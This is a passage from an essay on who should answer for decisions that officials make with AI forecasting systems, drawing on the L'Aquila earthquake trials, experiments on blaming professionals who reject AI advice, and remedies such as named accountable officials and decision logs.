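After months of small tremors around the Italian city of L'Aquila, six scientists and a senior civil-protection official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, met on 31 March 2009 to assess the danger. Before the meeting, De Bernardinis told a television reporter that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed that people could relax over a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people, and some families who usually slept outdoors after a strong tremor had stayed inside.

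In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and De Bernardinis of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. The case against them was that they had assessed the risk superficially and reassured the public, though many people abroad thought the court had punished scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both results in 2015.

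The final outcome suggests a reasonable rule for AI suppliers. A forecaster who gives a 2% chance of an earthquake shouldn't be liable just because one happens. But saying that tremors make a large earthquake less likely misstates the risk, and people may rely on it. Similarly, a supplier should answer for a summary in which the minister reads "no coup is expected" when the forecast below it gives a 20% chance of one.

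The first verdict also shows the danger of going further, because several leading members of Italy's risk commission resigned in protest. If forecasters could go to prison for missed disasters but faced no penalty for false alarms, those who stayed would have good reason to report higher probabilities than they believed.

### Experiments on blame in medicine

Most experiments on whether people blame a professional more for rejecting a machine's advice have been in medicine. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, reports one in which 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories. In each story, an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants then judged how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

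When the system recommended standard treatment, doctors who accepted the advice were safer from blame than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended something unusual, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment had no similar protection. People apparently give doctors some credit for following standard practice and some for following the system's advice.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues ran a study of radiologists in 2025. They asked 1,334 American adults to imagine that a patient was suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The table shows how many thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care:

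| What the AI system did | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI system | 56% | 65% |
| It missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| It found the problem | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in each case, but people blamed him considerably more when the machine had given a correct warning. The machine's agreement reduced the blame little, if at all, since the small differences between the first two rows could be chance. In another version, participants learned that half of the machine's positive findings were false alarms. The share who blamed the radiologist then fell from 73% to 49% for the brain bleed, and by less for the cancer.

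These results may partly carry over to politics. Something similar probably happened with bail in Kentucky, where a recommendation seems to have protected lenient judges from criticism. But the participants were members of the public reading short stories, and every story ended in harm, so the experiments did not test false alarms. Unlike most medical conditions, a possible coup also has no standard response. Voters may care more about a minister's party than about whether she followed the software. The finding about error rates seems the most useful for governments, because it suggests a committee will judge an official more fairly if it knows how often the system is wrong.

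### How blame makes officials defer

If ignoring a system attracts more blame than following it, officials have a reason to defer even when they know better. Suppose the minister cares only about her own career. A false alarm costs her *F* and a coup that traps the families costs her *M*. She will bring them home if her own estimate of the probability is above

*F* / (*F* + *M*)

The figures below are invented but follow the pattern in the experiments, with the added assumption that a system's advice also affects the blame for false alarms.

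| Situation | *F* | *M* | She brings them home above |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no system | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| The system recommends bringing them home | 0.5 | 19.5 | 2.5% |
| The system recommends leaving them there | 2 | 3 | 40% |

Her personal threshold happens to match the ministry's when she has no system to consult, but once she has one, she follows its advice even against her own information. If the system recommends bringing the families home, she does so even if the ambassador's news has lowered her estimate to 4%. If it recommends leaving them there, she does so even if an informer's report has raised her estimate to 30%. She does this to protect herself, not because she believes the system, so it isn't automation bias. The ministry loses the benefit of what she knows.

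This pressure can improve decisions. Most of the American bail judges who overruled an algorithm would have had better results if they had followed it, though the pressure would also have discouraged the minority whose overrides helped. Under a better rule, officials could override the system without blame if they recorded a specific reason, and would face criticism if they followed it despite clear evidence that it was wrong.

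### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to name in advance the person who will answer for a decision. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) proposes five principles for policymakers: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Its accountability principle makes a specific person answerable for each decision to which a model contributed, and that person can't pass the responsibility to the model. The political scientist Eva Erman likewise told IFFS that there must be a human somewhere in the chain who can be held accountable.

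Requiring a responsible person "somewhere in the chain" isn't enough, because the operators at Three Mile Island would meet that requirement. Fourie and colleagues partly answer this objection by adding that accountability is possible only where there is already control and rigour. The institution must be able to do the work without the model, and people must check the model's output. So the person named should have the time, information and power to refuse the advice. If the duty officer can't refuse it because she has only five minutes, the ministry should instead name whoever set that limit.

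A named official can do little to justify herself without records. For each important decision, the ministry should log the forecast, the model version, the threshold, the official's own estimate, and her decision and reasons, all before anyone knows the outcome. In Valencia, the judge has had to reconstruct one day from hidden videos and deleted messages. Logs also let a minister who had good reasons for ignoring a warning prove it.

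There is some evidence that this would improve the decisions themselves. In a 1999 research review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability makes people think more carefully only when they know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know and which cares more about how they decided than about the result. Having a neutral auditor read the log comes close to meeting these conditions, but if a hostile committee reads it after a disaster, officials may learn to leave out anything informative. Keeping the log confidential for a time would help, although it would also benefit officials with something to hide.

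Neither remedy compensates anybody. When an agency's use of a system wrongly harms identifiable people, the agency should compensate them without making them prove which official was at fault. Someone with a false debt shouldn't have to work out whether a programmer, a manager or a minister caused it. But taxpayers pay the compensation, so officials may not be much more careful next time. Compensation also works poorly for general policy, because a government could hardly have a foreign policy if it had to compensate everyone who lost from a decision about an alliance.

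The developer's duties should concern what only the developer can know. It should disclose the system's record on comparable questions, warn about known weaknesses, announce changes to the model before they take effect, and keep enough data for an inquiry to rerun a forecast. Contracts can require all this now. In Europe, the new Product Liability Directive may add to these duties, since it treats software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. But it deals with injury and damage to property or data, and a claimant would still have to show that the software was defective. A log showing ten coups after a hundred forecasts of 3% would be strong evidence of a defect, though a single coup after such a forecast would not show one.

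Logs are probably the best place to start, because the other remedies depend on them. None of the four remedies helps much when a legislature has to investigate a bad system that it approved. Giving the investigation to people who gain from finding mistakes would partly address this. By convention, an opposition member chairs the British House of Commons committee that examines public spending, and a similar committee could review ignored warnings as well as disasters.
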